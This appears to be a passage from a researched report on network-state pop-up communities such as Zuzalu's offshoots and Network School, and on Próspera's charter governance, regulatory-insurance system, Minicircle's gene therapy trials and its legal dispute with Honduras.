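Edge City, founded by Janine Leger and Timour Kosters, turned the pop-up into a business. In June 2024 it ran Edge Esmeralda, a month-long gathering in Northern California that became a recurring event. In *Let a thousand societies bloom*, Buterin admires how Edge City has made organising pop-ups routine and says he has heard that it now brings in more cash than it spends. Gitcoin presents this as an established success, though Edge City's accounts are not public. Buterin also notes that Edge City "is not cheap to attend". Unlike Zuzalu, which was subsidised, it has to cover its costs.

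Vitalia ran from 6 January to 1 March 2024 in Próspera, the Honduran zone. Its founders, Niklas Anzinger and Laurence Ion, wanted it to lead to a permanent settlement for longevity research. Anzinger later continued in Próspera under the name Infinita, while Ion started Viva, which is listed on the 2025 programme of Frontier Tower, a San Francisco hub.

That autumn several groups went to Chiang Mai in northern Thailand at once, shortly before Devcon met in Bangkok. The community's slides list eight pop-ups there in November 2024. Buterin remembers five to ten, each of which independently brought 30 to 300 people. He now considers this the most sustainable way to gather a large crowd, since no single organiser has to recruit everyone or bear the whole loss if people stay away. Mu was among the groups that returned to Chiang Mai. ShanhaiWoo, another offshoot of Zuzalu, also gathered there,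 and Buterin praises it for trying to build an environment with its own look and culture.

### Forking in place of voting

Buterin describes Vitalia's split as an example of "forking as governance". A founder or small team runs each event as they see fit, and anyone who dislikes the result can start another and try to attract people to it. Copying software leaves the original intact, but Vitalia's founders could not copy its members or donors. A short event is still easier to fork than a town. Once the gathering ended on 1 March, the two founders had no streets or schools to divide, and members could follow either or both.

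Buterin thinks the short length of pop-ups explains why two of the movement's early ambitions, new voting systems and legal autonomy, tend to get dropped. Residents who spend a week designing a constitution for a 30-day event have three weeks left to live under it. New laws have a similar problem, since a company, a court case or a building project usually takes far longer than a month. Medicine may be an exception, because a visitor can receive in one afternoon a treatment that regulators at home forbid. That probably helps explain why the pop-up that met in a zone was the one about longevity.

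Forking has drawbacks that Buterin mentions less. It suits people who have the time, money and following to launch a rival event. Everyone else chooses among founders and has no vote on what they do. Forking also relies on the community having no shared property to divide. If a community buys a building and then splits, its factions cannot both keep it, and people who have moved there cannot just wait a few weeks for an event to end. So Buterin's case for permanent hubs weakens his case for forking, and communities that settle down will need to give members some say in how they are run.

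He seems to accept this. He says governance among these groups is in a "trough of disillusionment" because they formalised it too early, and he expects interest to return once the communities prove lasting. He hopes that AI will spare voters from reading everything, and that zero-knowledge proofs will free them from worrying about how their vote looks to others and prevent them from selling it.

### Shorter, smaller and more generic

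In December 2025 Buterin worried that pop-ups were becoming shorter, smaller and more generic over time, and might end up as "a few more conferences and hackerspaces". The dates of the better-known events only partly support his claim.

| Gathering | Place | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zuzalu | Montenegro | 25 March to 25 May 2023 | 2 months |
| ZuConnect | Istanbul | 29 October to 11 November 2023 | 2 weeks |
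| Vitalia | Próspera | 6 January to 1 March 2024 | 8 weeks |
| Edge Esmeralda | Northern California | June 2024 | 1 month |
| Vitalist Bay (longevity) | Berkeley | 4 April to 29 May 2025 | 8 weeks |
| ZuBerlin | Berlin | 13 to 22 June 2025 | 10 days |
| Frontier Tower pop-up | San Francisco | 20 June to 4 August 2025 | 6 weeks |

The 2025 dates are those the organisers announced. Two years after Zuzalu, longevity groups were still planning eight-week stays. A retreat near Santa Cruz, described at the March 2025 community meeting, was much shorter, at three to five days for 20 to 30 people. Few organisers publish attendance, so Buterin's claim about size is based mostly on his own observations, though he has probably visited more of these places than anyone.

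His explanation is convincing whatever the exact trend. Short leases cost more than long ones, and organisers who are new to a place often get a bad deal. They also have little time to adapt the space. ShanhaiWoo had 40 days and could often manage only paper and cardboard decorations. Many events scheduled so many talks that they exhausted him. He recommends "a college at 25% intensity", with agreed hours and days when nothing is scheduled.

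Involving local people was harder still. A subject that few people in the world care about will interest hardly anyone in a country of one to five million. Buterin advises organisers to look among the country's emigrants too, and to come back for years. Having a building makes it easier to keep returning, get cheaper rent and customise the space more deeply. By the end of 2025 he was urging Zuzalu's offshoots to open permanent nodes.

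Two of the hubs Buterin names grew directly out of this community. Frontier Tower is a 16-storey building in downtown San Francisco. The organisers announced in April 2025 that its purchase was complete. A month earlier they were advertising membership, which covered a place to work and meet, at $120 to $190 a month. In June the building had co-working space and a laboratory, while a clinic and living quarters were still "soon". 4seas has two sites in Chiang Mai, one in the city and one in the mountains, where the flags of friendly communities hang. Buterin thinks nobody would mistake its city branch for an average co-working space, but he fears that all the hubs will become average co-working spaces.

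### Network School

Srinivasan opened Network School in September 2024 in Forest City, on an artificial island in the Malaysian state of Johor. Malaysia had just made Forest City a special financial zone with a corporate tax rate of 5 per cent, but the city council's ordinary licensing rules still applied to the school. The Chinese developer Country Garden had planned Forest City for 700,000 people. About 10,000 had moved in by 2025, according to the writer Sam Venis, who visited that October and wrote about the school in the American magazine The Point.

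Srinivasan advertised a location less than an hour from Singapore, but a resident who writes as siteshps put the journey at an hour and a half with a border crossing in *The Network School*. The campus took over parts of the Forest City Marina Hotel, which had a café, a library and a gym, and the campus also had a co-working office about a kilometre away. Residents who committed to a year lived in apartments opposite. In July 2025 a shared room cost $1,500 a month and a private one $3,000, with meals included. *Booted from Malaysia, tech guru Balaji Srinivasan finds a new patron* (Ang, 2026) reports that participants considered this cheap, since similar programmes in Silicon Valley and the United Arab Emirates cost three to five times as much.

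The Indian Panorama reports that the school chose its first 128 residents, for a 90-day pilot, from more than 4,000 applicants. Later figures vary. *Blockchain Nation-Building Test in Malaysia* (Mori, 2025) cites a Bloomberg count of nearly 400 in August 2025, but that October the founding director, Jackson Steger, told visitors there were about 250 and that he hoped for 1,000. In July 2026 immigration officials identified 430 people linked to the school, according to The Star's *Immigration unable to trace 19 foreigners linked to Network School* (2026), though they may not all have lived there at the same time.

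In his recruiting post Srinivasan told applicants that the more respect they had for established institutions, the less suitable they would be. In practice selection was loose, and Siteshps found that many in his group of just over 100 had only a vague idea of the school's purpose. Most were in their twenties, about four in five were men, and Indians were the largest nationality. They exercised together, gave one another talks and could earn cryptocurrency for small tasks such as cutting clips from Srinivasan's podcast. Siteshps enjoyed the month but doubted that it had much to do with founding a country. Of the seven steps in Srinivasan's book, the school had reached the stage of living together. It leased everything, had no plan for its own food, energy or defence, and could reverse any decision it made.

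### The founder and the mould

The school's first crisis tested the book's theory of founder rule. The hotel had stood empty in a tropical climate, and about a month after the opening several residents blamed mould for health problems. Venis obtained recordings of what followed from a researcher close to the school. At a heated meeting, Srinivasan said he thought the complaints were "a social contagion". An employee then presented a five-step plan for dealing with the mould. Four days later, Srinivasan told residents that he was restarting the community as a "tech tribe" that would renovate distressed property. They could "double opt in" by volunteering for one, ten or a hundred hours a week, or leave.

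Some residents told Venis that the school had thrown out dissenters and made people sign non-disclosure agreements, and he saw a contract that barred signatories from talking to the mainstream press. Srinivasan did not respond to the magazine's requests for comment. A year later, Venis found many dehumidifiers but no mould, so the repairs seem to have worked.

Srinivasan relies on people's freedom to leave to keep founders in check. Residents had that freedom and some used it, but their leaving removed the critics, much as Hirschman would have predicted, and the founder had thousands of applicants to replace them. A current or former student asked Venis, "What kind of user is more locked in than a homeowner?" Lock-in is a small danger at a school with monthly fees, but it would be a serious one in the towns Srinivasan wants to build, where members would own their homes.

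### How Malaysia closed it

Until July 2026 the school got on well with the authorities. The digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, visited in April and called it an "emerging destination for global technology talent". In May Malay Mail (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that Srinivasan had shown a prototype of a redesigned visa website in private talks and raised the idea of fast-track visas for his participants.

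On 10 July the school advertised its location as a "man-made island near Singapore". Internet users worked out that the island was Malaysian. The same day a pro-Palestinian group accused the school of bringing in Israelis. Malaysia does not recognise Israel and generally bars Israeli passport holders, though Venis notes that it does not explicitly forbid Israelis to enter on another country's passport. Srinivasan had once described his strategy as "tech Zionism", which made matters worse.

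Investigators found no breach of the travel rules, but the city council closed the school on other grounds. The Star's *Johor authorities revoke Network School's business licences* (2026) reports that, after four inspections between 12 and 20 July, the council said one of the school's two units had no business licence, the other was licensed only as an office, and the sign outside did not match the approved design. On 21 July the council revoked the school's licences and ordered it to stop operating the next day. Bernama's *MDEC Takes Immediate Action To Revoke Malaysia Digital Status* (2026) reports that the national digital agency moved the same day to withdraw the operator's special status for technology companies.

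These violations may well have been real, but the school had operated for almost two years, and a minister had visited it in April, before anyone acted on them. The timing suggests that public anger led to the inspections and that the licences provided a legal reason. A community that depends on official goodwill faces this risk whenever its paperwork is imperfect.

Srinivasan tried both of Hirschman's remedies, voice and exit. He asked to meet the prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, and he threatened to freeze his companies' investments, which he put at more than 100 million ringgit, or about $25 million. In a 32-minute video he suggested he could take the school elsewhere. Venis thinks the government took this as a threat. The state could easily afford to lose the money, and backing down would have looked bad to voters. A Johor official quoted in The Star's *No appeal by Network School operator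 so far, says Johor exco man* (2026) said the revocation was permanent and the operator had not appealed.

CTech's *Balaji Srinivasan wanted a network state. He found the limits of sovereignty* (2026) concludes that would-be digital states still depend on the governments whose land they occupy. Patri Friedman, an investor in such projects, told Venis the opposite, that another state will always be willing to make a deal. Srinivasan's experience supports Friedman, since he signed an agreement with Kazakhstan the day after the council's decision. But his residents lost their homes and neighbours at a day's notice. The Star's *Network School closed in Johor* (2026) describes them saying goodbye in a hotel lobby, with most expected to return to their own countries.

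### The move to Kazakhstan

The Kazakh agreement is a five-year memorandum with the Ministry of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Development. It covers joint events and hackathons, and Srinivasan said the new campus would come with faster visas. Astana TV's *Network School Астанада ресми түрде іске қосылды* (2026) covers the official launch in early September at a state AI centre in the capital, with the minister present. The programme resembles the Malaysian one but adds a track for families with children. In *Qué pinta Farcaster en el proyecto de Balaji en Kazajistán*, Fernandez (2026) reports that by October Srinivasan was planning communities that would offer housing, training and jobs. Kemelova's *Tokayev Meets Network School Founder, Welcomes Launch of Kazakhstan Branch* (2026) reports that President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev received him on 4 November and thanked him for investing in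 an AI film festival.

This gives the school a more powerful ally than it had in Johor, but it also ties the school more closely to one government, which is odd for a network state.

Jeff Yew, a Malaysian crypto investor, is considering a technology campus with a "Malaysia first" approach at the empty site and has had early talks with Srinivasan's team, according to Business Today's *Malaysian Investor Plans To Revive US$100 Billion Forest City, Takeover Network School* (2026).

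### Work on AI and defensive technology

AI appeared on many programmes, mostly as a subject for talks. Frontier Tower devoted two weeks of its 2025 pop-up to AI, between longevity and crypto, and ran a six-week incubator and a hackathon alongside. ZuBerlin listed AI after Ethereum research and cryptography. Network School residents could attend a weekly AI talk. None of these places has become known for AI safety research. Their most visible AI product is Suma, a bot that ZuBerlin's team built to summarise the events' group chats, which they found unreadable.

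Defensive technology did only slightly better. Organisers in Recife, Brazil, planned a pop-up for October 2025 explicitly to help d/acc take root in the country. They wanted to use the city's regulatory sandbox, which lets firms test products under relaxed rules, but in June they were still discussing terms with the municipality and worried about timing. Californian supporters held a d/acc day at a university in March 2025, which ran from 10 a.m. to 5:30 p.m. Nobody screened the community's projects for d/acc values. A payments start-up told the February 2025 town hall that it had found a "legal loophole" that let people turn card payments into cryptocurrency without identity checks, which is closer to regulatory arbitrage than to defence.

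Gitcoin credits Zuzalu and its successors with hundreds of projects, companies and funds in the first year, but admits that much of the benefit is hard to measure. It singles out two products, Daimo and Zupass. Daimo is a payments app whose makers had noticed that nobody at Zuzalu used crypto for everyday purchases. Communities outside the Zuzalu circle now use Zupass for tickets, polls and identity. Zupass is the better example of d/acc, but it dates from Zuzalu itself, before its successors.

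## How Próspera's law and businesses work

Próspera has far more legal autonomy than Network School had in Malaysia. The zone, on the Honduran island of Roatán, has its own civil law, taxes, regulators and arbitrators.

Próspera's powers come from a 2013 Honduran law that let private investors organise Zones for Employment and Economic Development (ZEDEs). Honduras has since repealed the law and the company behind Próspera has sued to keep its rights, but the zone still operates. Próspera acknowledges on its help pages that the Honduran constitution, treaties and criminal law apply there. The zone can write its own rules on most other matters, including contracts, labour, finance and medicine.

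Honduras Próspera Inc. is registered in Delaware and run by Erick Brimen, who moved to the United States from Venezuela. Inside Climate News' *In Honduras, Libertarians and Legal Claims Threaten to Bankrupt a Nation* traces the company's funding to Pronomos Capital, a fund for charter cities. The fund's backers include the investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen. Andreessen's manifesto prompted Buterin's d/acc essay.

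### Who makes the law

Nine trustees govern the zone. Under Próspera ZEDE's *Amended and Restated Charter & Bylaws*, the company chooses four of them. Residents choose another four, but landowners fill two of those seats until the zone has more than 6,000 residents per square kilometre. The ninth trustee is the technical secretary, the zone's chief official, whom a national oversight committee must approve. Candidates for that post must first sign an agreement with the company to abide by the charter.

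In a crowded city, residents would choose a majority of the council, which the charter lists among their democratic rights. But they could not make law on their own, because every statute, regulation and resolution needs six votes and the council has only five members besides the company's four trustees. Those four can block anything by voting together.

Until August 2025 landowners had one vote for each square metre they owned, and tenants had none. The company acquired the zone's original 60 acres, according to Impunity Observer, and those carried about 243,000 votes. The council now decides whether landowners vote and under what rules. Adding sparsely populated land makes the density threshold harder to reach. Fewer than 1,500 people would have been enough on the original 60 acres, but the zone has since taken in more land, including a golf resort in 2022. Other landowners can add their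 land only with the company's consent.

The present council is further from the design. Próspera ZEDE's website lists seven members: the technical secretary, four company representatives and two representatives of property owners. None of those listed represents residents, although the same page says residents have seats. Brimen is the council's secretary, and except in emergencies the council cannot act without him or his delegate.

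Once the zone has more than 10,000 residents, it must put each new rule to a vote, and residents can repeal it within a week. Repeal requires a majority of everyone entitled to vote, so at a turnout of 60 per cent, more than four in five of those voting would have to oppose the rule. Residents can change the council only if six trustees agree to hold a referendum, or after 35 years if an ombudsman calls one. Any new method of choosing trustees would apply to one seat every seven years, starting with the residents' own seats.

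Honduras was supposed to supervise Próspera through the oversight committee, whose members the president appointed. The committee had 60 days to reject a statute and 15 to reject a regulation. Anything it did not reject in time counted as approved, even if the committee had never met. The first members included Ronald Reagan's son and the American anti-tax campaigner Grover Norquist. Astral Codex Ten's *Prospectus On Próspera* describes their replacements as so inoffensive that nobody had reported who they were.

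*A Private Government in Honduras Moves Forward* criticizes the result as "highly corporatized", with few openings for participation. The zone responds that trustees, unlike politicians, owe residents a legal duty of care. That argument would be stronger if the charter applied the duty to every trustee. Trustees chosen by the company may own shares in it, and this does not count as a conflict of interest if they disclose the shares.

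The zone also relies on consent. Everyone who joins signs a contract called an agreement of coexistence, and full-time residents are promised that later changes in the law will not harm them, which few democracies offer. Srinivasan also defends founder rule by appealing to consent, and the argument has the same weakness here for people who have bought a home. It also doesn't cover the people of the neighbouring village of Crawfish Rock, who never signed anything and have no vote.

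### Taxes and courts

Próspera charges a 10 per cent tax on income earned in the zone, a 1 per cent annual tax on the value of land, and a 5 per cent value-added tax on retail sales. Its website also advertises that total taxes are capped at 7.5 per cent of the zone's output, but under the charter the cap takes effect in 2030 or when the population passes 50,000, whichever comes later.

Hondurans who have recently lived elsewhere in the country pay the 10 per cent tax on everything above $8,000. Foreigners can negotiate a cap, a tax break or a lump sum instead. But full-time residence costs foreigners $1,300 a year and Hondurans $260.

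The national ZEDE law set Honduras's share at 12 per cent of the zone's tax revenue. A firm with a profit of $1 million would pay the zone $100,000, of which $12,000 would go to the state. Under the charter, the zone holds Honduras's share in escrow if anyone brings claims against the country over events in or around Próspera. On that wording, the company's own lawsuit would be grounds for withholding the money.

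Próspera's civil law is the Roatán Common Law Code, assembled from American legal reference works. Residents agree to take disputes to the Próspera Arbitration Center unless they have contracted for another forum. The charter provides for a special court, whose judges may serve as arbitrators at the same time. Próspera's *Legal Stability Disclosure and Disclaimer* (2024) lists the arbitration centre among the company's affiliates. So a resident with a complaint against the zone would normally argue it before a body tied to the company that appoints the largest bloc on the council. Disputes about the charter itself can go to the American Arbitration Association, which is a real safeguard. An ombudsman can also sue the zone on residents' behalf, but must personally pay the other side's costs if arbitrators find the case frivolous.

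### How a firm chooses its regulator

Most firms in Próspera need only follow the common law code. Those in medicine, finance, construction, energy and some other industries must choose what they will answer to. Buterin, in *Network sovereignties are at least four different concepts in one category*, describes the choice as one between a major country's law and liability insurance. The rules are a little stricter than that, since medical and financial firms need insurance whatever they choose. The options, which Daniel Frazee explains in *The Role of Regulatory Insurance for Traditionally Regulated Industries*, one of the zone's online guides, are these:

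- **Adopt a recognised country's rules.** The list has about 30 countries, Honduras and the United States among them. The firm must name an actual place, such as Houston, and follow its federal, state and city rules as if it were there. Houston's inspectors will not fly to Roatán, so the test is good faith. Frazee suggests hiring a retired inspector to swear that the firm would have passed.
- **Propose its own rules.** The firm presents a draft at a public council meeting, with a scientific way of measuring whether the rules achieve their aims. Other firms can use the rules if the council approves them. The firm can operate under its draft while it waits.
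- **Make no choice.** The firm then answers only to the common law's standard of reasonable care. If it wrongfully injures someone, it pays triple damages and the victim's legal fees, and its owners and managers are personally liable up to the amount they invested or their last year's salary.

A clinic that wants to inject patients with a gene therapy no country has approved would go through roughly the following steps.

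1. It registers, passes a background check and signs the agreement of coexistence. A company pays $130 a year.
2. It picks its rules. Houston's would bring in the American ban on selling unapproved drugs. The clinic could propose its own, but the zone already has a Medical Innovation and Safety Regulation, which another firm may find acceptable too. If it makes no choice, its staff cannot call themselves doctors, as Frazee notes in *Health Industry Regulation*.
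3. It applies for insurance. The insurer wants a description of the treatment, the staff's CVs, the consent forms and the name of an expert who will vouch for the clinic. The required cover is $500,000, and the zone's own insurer may charge at most $7,080 a year for it.
4. It opens under an interim policy. The insurer's auditor can inspect it extensively, and the insurer can suspend it almost at will. Within three to six months the auditor recommends permanent terms.
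5. Under the permanent policy, the expert certifies compliance, usually every quarter, and the auditor makes random checks about twice a year. The clinic pays for both. The expert is personally liable for triple damages for certifying fraudulently.
6. It tells each patient which rules it follows. Without informed consent, the law presumes that the injection was an assault, except in an emergency.

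Suppose a patient proves harm worth $200,000. If the clinic had chosen a set of rules, the award would be $200,000 and the insurer would pay it. If it had not chosen one, the award would be $600,000 plus legal fees. The insurer would pay $500,000, and the clinic and perhaps its owners would pay the rest.

Practitioners in Próspera may use any drug or device that Honduras or a listed country has approved, in the approved way. This rule is hard to object to, and it lets a patient get a medicine that Japan has approved but the United States has not yet reviewed. The rules for treatments that nobody has approved are more radical, with insurers doing much of what regulators do elsewhere.

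### Why insurance might replace inspectors

The case for compulsory insurance starts from the fact that a company can lose only what it has. A firm with $1 million in assets might sell a product that has a 2 per cent chance each year of causing $10 million in harm. A precaution costing $50,000 a year would cut that chance to 1 per cent.

| Expected yearly cost | Without the precaution | With it | Saved |
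|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to everyone | $200,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Loss to the uninsured firm | $20,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Premium for full cover | $200,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |

The precaution is worth taking, since it prevents $100,000 of expected harm for $50,000. The uninsured firm skips it anyway, because the firm can lose at most its $1 million and the precaution therefore saves it only $10,000. If the law makes the firm insure the full $10 million, and the insurer prices the policy by the risk, spending $50,000 on the precaution saves the firm $100,000 in premiums, so it takes the precaution without any official telling it to. A firm that cannot afford the premium closes, which is the right result if its profits are smaller than the harm it can expect to cause.

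Every step depends on full insurance at premiums that match the risk, and Próspera's rules provide neither. If the same firm held the policy that the zone requires of a clinic, it would be covered for only $500,000. At a 2 per cent risk the fair premium would be $10,000, but the zone's insurer can charge no more than $7,080. At a 1 per cent risk the fair premium would be $5,000. By cutting the risk from 2 to 1 per cent, the precaution would therefore save the firm $2,080 in premiums and $10,000 in expected losses of its own assets. The firm would skip the precaution, because it costs $50,000 and saves only about $12,000. Triple damages would not help, because the firm could not pay even the original $10 million.

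The cap also stops premiums from reflecting higher risks. A premium of $7,080 for $500,000 of cover is a fair price for a risk of about 1.4 per cent a year. Above that level, clinics pay the same whether their risk is 2 per cent or 5 per cent. Outside insurers have no cap, but a risky clinic would not go to one that charged more. Such a clinic stays careful because its insurer can inspect it and shut it down, and an insurer that uses this power does much the same job as a government inspector.

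Who the insurer is therefore matters a great deal. The company's sales page, *The World's Most Flexible Jurisdiction for Health & Biotech*, has a diagram of four insurers competing for a firm's business. Frazee's guides name only one, the Próspera Insurance Company, an affiliate of the contractor that runs the zone's services, and describe competitors as something the rules are meant to encourage. An independent insurer loses money when it accepts a dangerous clinic. An insurer run by the zone has a reason to accept the clinic anyway, because the zone wants tenants and fees. If a patient is then injured, an affiliate of the company hears the case.

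The system also handles harms poorly when they appear late or have many possible causes. If a patient develops cancer eight years after an injection, an arbitrator may be unable to tell whether the injection caused it. Próspera's insurance policies also pay only for claims filed while the policy is running. A clinic could close after five years, let its policy lapse and leave later victims with nobody to sue. Most patients who get experimental treatments fly home to doctors who may not connect a later illness to the treatment.

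Some losses are also too large for any insurer. A laboratory accident that started an epidemic could cost billions, far more than premiums from a few dozen firms would cover. According to Frazee's *Regulatory Insurance Explained*, outside insurers must reinsure half their liabilities and keep 12 per cent of their premiums in reserve. An insurer that matched the $7,080 price would set aside about $850 for each clinic. A hundred clinics would give it a reserve of $85,000 in the first year, while a single full claim would cost it $250,000 even after reinsurance. For catastrophic risks, the zone is probably wise to rely on a conventional rule that restricts abnormally dangerous materials, including some biological ones.

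Even a perfect insurer would not catch a treatment that is safe but ineffective, because it causes no injuries to claim for. The company says that bringing a treatment to market costs about $300,000 in Próspera and $300 million under the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). But much of the American cost pays for trials that test whether the drug works, so Próspera's patients get the treatment sooner but know less about it.

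### Minicircle's gene therapy

Minicircle, a start-up from Austin, Texas, is the best-known business to use this freedom. Its investors include Thiel and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, according to Entrepreneur's *This Gene Therapy Startup Wants to Change the Way We Age*. Its main product is a plasmid, a small ring of DNA, that carries the gene for follistatin. This protein blocks one of the body's natural limits on muscle growth. A clinician injects the plasmid into the patient's belly fat, where some cells take it up and make extra follistatin. The company estimates that they do so for up to a year. The plasmid does not become part of the patient's genome, so the effect should fade. Inside Climate News put the price of an anti-ageing gene therapy on the island at $25,000.

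The company ran a trial on Roatán from August 2022 to August 2023, enrolling 43 of a planned 50 people. News2Share (2023) attended a dinner for the first six to receive the injection, one of whom was also an investor. MedPath's copy of the trial's registry entry lists "openness to morphological change" among the requirements for taking part. Staff drew blood just before the injection and three months later, and participants could report side effects on an online form.

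According to a summary of the company's preprint by Gene Food, a nutrition site, follistatin in the blood roughly doubled, while body fat and a measure of biological age based on chemical marks on DNA both fell. These are encouraging signs that the plasmid does something. But the trial had no untreated group and compared people only with themselves before the injection, so it can't show how much of the change came from the therapy. People who travel to a Caribbean island for a muscle-building injection may well also start training harder and eating better, which would reduce body fat. The trial also did not show that anyone would live longer, and with 43 people it would probably have missed a serious side effect that occurs in one person in a hundred.

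Outside opinion is mostly sceptical. The LessWrong post *On Minicircle* endorses Max Berry's conclusion that the therapy was unlikely to be effective, partly because the company used a poor method of getting the DNA into cells. Follistatin itself is a reasonable target. *Grip strength as a systems biomarker of aging*, a review article, cites early trials in which patients with muscle-wasting diseases kept producing the protein and showed some signs of better function. However, those trials treated people who were ill and, unlike Minicircle, used a virus to deliver the gene.

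Four years after its first trial began, Minicircle is adding products faster than it is gathering evidence for them. A newer study combines follistatin with klotho, another protein linked to ageing, and again has no placebo group. According to CenterWatch's *Safety and Efficacy of Klotho and Follistatin Gene Therapy*, staff in the United States only carry out the tests before and after treatment, and patients receive the injection where the FDA has no authority. In June 2026, Flook's *Unregulated gene therapy for longevity to launch* reported a waiting list for a klotho therapy that had not yet been tested in rigorous trials, which the company planned to offer in Honduras, the Bahamas and Panama.

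Próspera's law makes experimental treatments easier to offer and gives injured patients a clearer route to compensation, but it did not bring experimental medicine to Roatán. The clinic where Minicircle treats people on the island, the Global Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, has been in business for more than eleven years by Próspera's own account, so it opened before the zone existed. Companies can evidently also sell experimental injections in the Bahamas and Panama, which have no equivalent of Próspera.

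### Other businesses, residents and money

Medical companies attract the most attention in the zone, which also hosts other businesses. Inside Climate News found a Bitcoin centre, a firm that implants electronic devices under the skin, and a 14-storey tower about 1,000 feet from the centre of Crawfish Rock. The tower's developer got its permits from the zone, not from any local or national authority. Unlimited Bio, another gene therapy company, is working with the same clinic as Minicircle on a 12-person trial without a control group, listed in Decentrialz's *CALM-AF-AI*. Infinita, the group that continued one branch of Vitalia, is building a longevity district. La Prensa's *Próspera firma alianza con empresa alemana y anuncia proyectos de innovación* (2026) reports that a more conventional partner, a subsidiary of the German company Merck KGaA, agreed in July to promote life-science projects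 in the zone.

No independent count of Próspera's residents, jobs or investment seems to exist. The company says it has registered more than 220 businesses, but that includes firms belonging to e-residents, who register online and may never visit. Copies of Wikipedia's article, such as the one on Kris Yotam's wiki, give a population of 2,000 in 2024. That figure probably counts e-residents too, because Buterin found only about 100 people living there.

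According to Impunity Observer, the zone expected $500 million in foreign investment and 10,000 direct jobs by 2025. Its tower, resort and few clinics seem unlikely to provide that many jobs. Some people in Crawfish Rock do work for Próspera, and one resident who does not work there told Inside Climate News that the zone had helped the village. Próspera's labour rules require nine in ten labourers to be Honduran and most employees to earn at least 10 per cent more than the national minimum wage, on top of employer payments into a benefit fund. The rules exempt interns, people new to their industry and those whom small businesses hire.

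AI and robotics hardly feature in Próspera. Buterin thought drones would suit the zone, and its website points newcomers to chatbots that answer legal questions. The zone's rules would matter more if an AI laboratory moved in. Software development is not on the list of regulated industries, so an AI developer would not have to choose a set of rules and would answer only to the common law code. It would need $20,000 of insurance as a full-time resident and none as an e-resident. A robot maker would count as a manufacturer and need $500,000 of insurance.

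## The dispute between Próspera and Honduras

Honduras repealed the law behind Próspera in April 2022, and in September 2024 its Supreme Court ruled that the law had never been valid. The zone is still operating. The company that runs it is suing Honduras for $1.63 billion, and in September 2026 the attorney general asked prosecutors to investigate two people connected with Próspera for treason.

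### A law in two versions

In 2011, two years after Romer proposed charter cities, the Honduran Congress created "special development regions" to attract investors. Romer advised the government until 2012, when he withdrew over a deal with investors that officials had not shown him. That October, the Constitutional Chamber of the Supreme Court struck down the law. CovertAction Magazine, a left-wing American publication, reports that President Porfirio Lobo later removed four justices who had ruled against it, though Congress formally did so in December 2012, after a separate quarrel over police reform. Their removal meant that different judges heard the next case.

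ICSID's *Decision on Preliminary Objections Under Article 10.20.5 of CAFTA-DR* (2025), the arbitrators' ruling in Próspera's case, describes the later history. (ICSID is the World Bank body that administers many lawsuits by foreign investors against states.) In 2013 Congress amended three articles of the constitution and passed the ZEDE law. The zones gained wide autonomy, but national law still governed defence, foreign relations, elections, passports and the justice system. A lawyer challenged the new version in January 2014, and the Supreme Court upheld it in May.

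Two legal provisions shaped the later dispute. The constitution required a local plebiscite before Congress created a zone, except in places with few inhabitants, so a developer who chose thinly settled land did not need a local vote. The ZEDE law also let a zone's technical secretary sign "legal stability agreements" with investors. If a later Congress repealed the law, it would stay in force for those investors for an agreed term of at least ten years.

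Brimen and his partners set up their company in August 2017. On 29 December it applied to create a zone on Roatán, saying it had secured rights to buy 188 acres between Pristine Bay and Crawfish Rock and was negotiating for another 350 nearby. The national oversight committee certified the zone the same day. The committee had presumably seen the plans earlier, but there was no time for a public hearing between the application and the approval.

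### The objections of Crawfish Rock

Crawfish Rock is a fishing village of a few hundred people, most of them English-speaking and of African descent. Its community council turned against the zone in 2020. Members said the company's representatives had first described a tourist development to them, and that they learned only later that the zone would have its own laws. The company, Honduras Próspera, however, says in its *Claimants' Memorial* (2025), its main written argument in the arbitration, that neighbouring communities supported the project in 2018 and 2019 and that it invested in their development.

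The villagers were most afraid of losing their land. The ZEDE law allowed the state to expropriate property for a zone, and although Brimen promised that Próspera would never accept expropriated land, a later owner or government might not feel bound by his promise. The villagers also had reason to expect the zone to grow. It started with 58 acres, and it would cover 978 acres by 2049 under the most cautious of four scenarios in the company's March 2020 financial plan.

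The zone's charter provides for police, an intelligence service, prosecutors and prisons, all under the zone's exclusive control. Villagers from next door who entered the zone would be subject to officials they could not vote for.

Opinion in the village is divided, since some residents have jobs in the zone. None of the villagers is a party to the arbitration, which is between the company and the state. Three outside applicants asked to make submissions in January 2025, and the tribunal turned them down for the time being. The tribunal invited new applications until 22 July in ICSID's *Procedural Order No 7* (2026), dated 6 May. Villagers could apply to submit their views, but they have no vote on a settlement and no claim to any of the money.

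### The repeal and the Supreme Court ruling

In July 2021 the rector of the national university challenged the ZEDE law in court. Xiomara Castro, the candidate of the left-wing Libre party, promised to repeal it and won the presidential election in November. *Honduras* (2026), an article in the Spanish left-wing outlet Tercera Información, describes the zones as a central issue in both that campaign and the 2025 campaign.

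Congress voted unanimously for repeal in April 2022, with support from members of the National Party, which had created the zones. It passed two decrees. The first would have removed the zones from the constitution, but it never took effect because the required second two-thirds vote in the next session never took place. The second repealed the ZEDE law immediately, and Castro signed it on 26 April. For more than two years, therefore, the constitution still allowed zones but no law governed them.

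The government did not close Próspera, but the company says officials obstructed it. According to its claim, the tax authority stopped handling requests for tax numbers from firms registered in the zone, the commercial registry refused to record some transactions, and some customs officers would not recognise the zone's authority. The company also complains of a police raid in October 2024. Brimen says that a government official threatened him with lynching and that he and his family stayed abroad for long periods.

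In the rector's lawsuit, a majority of the Constitutional Chamber found the whole framework unconstitutional in February 2024. Because the judges were not unanimous, the case went to the full Supreme Court, which ruled on 20 September 2024 that the framework was unconstitutional *ex tunc*, meaning from the outset. Unlike a repeal, which ends a law from a certain date and can leave earlier rights intact, such a ruling treats the law as if it had never existed, so the state can argue that nobody acquired any rights under it.

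The company calls the court "stacked" and the decision deeply flawed. The claim of stacking is harder to sustain because Congress chose the 15 justices in February 2023 in a bargain that gave Castro's party fewer than half the seats. Opponents of the zones make a similar accusation about the 2014 ruling that upheld the law, because Congress had removed four judges beforehand.

### The treaty claim

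Honduras Próspera wrote to the Honduran government in June and September 2022 asking for talks and, according to the tribunal, apparently received no answer. That December it began arbitration under the Dominican Republic-Central America-United States Free Trade Agreement (CAFTA-DR), which lets an investor from one member country sue another member country before a private tribunal. Honduras Próspera is a Delaware company, so it counts as an American investor.

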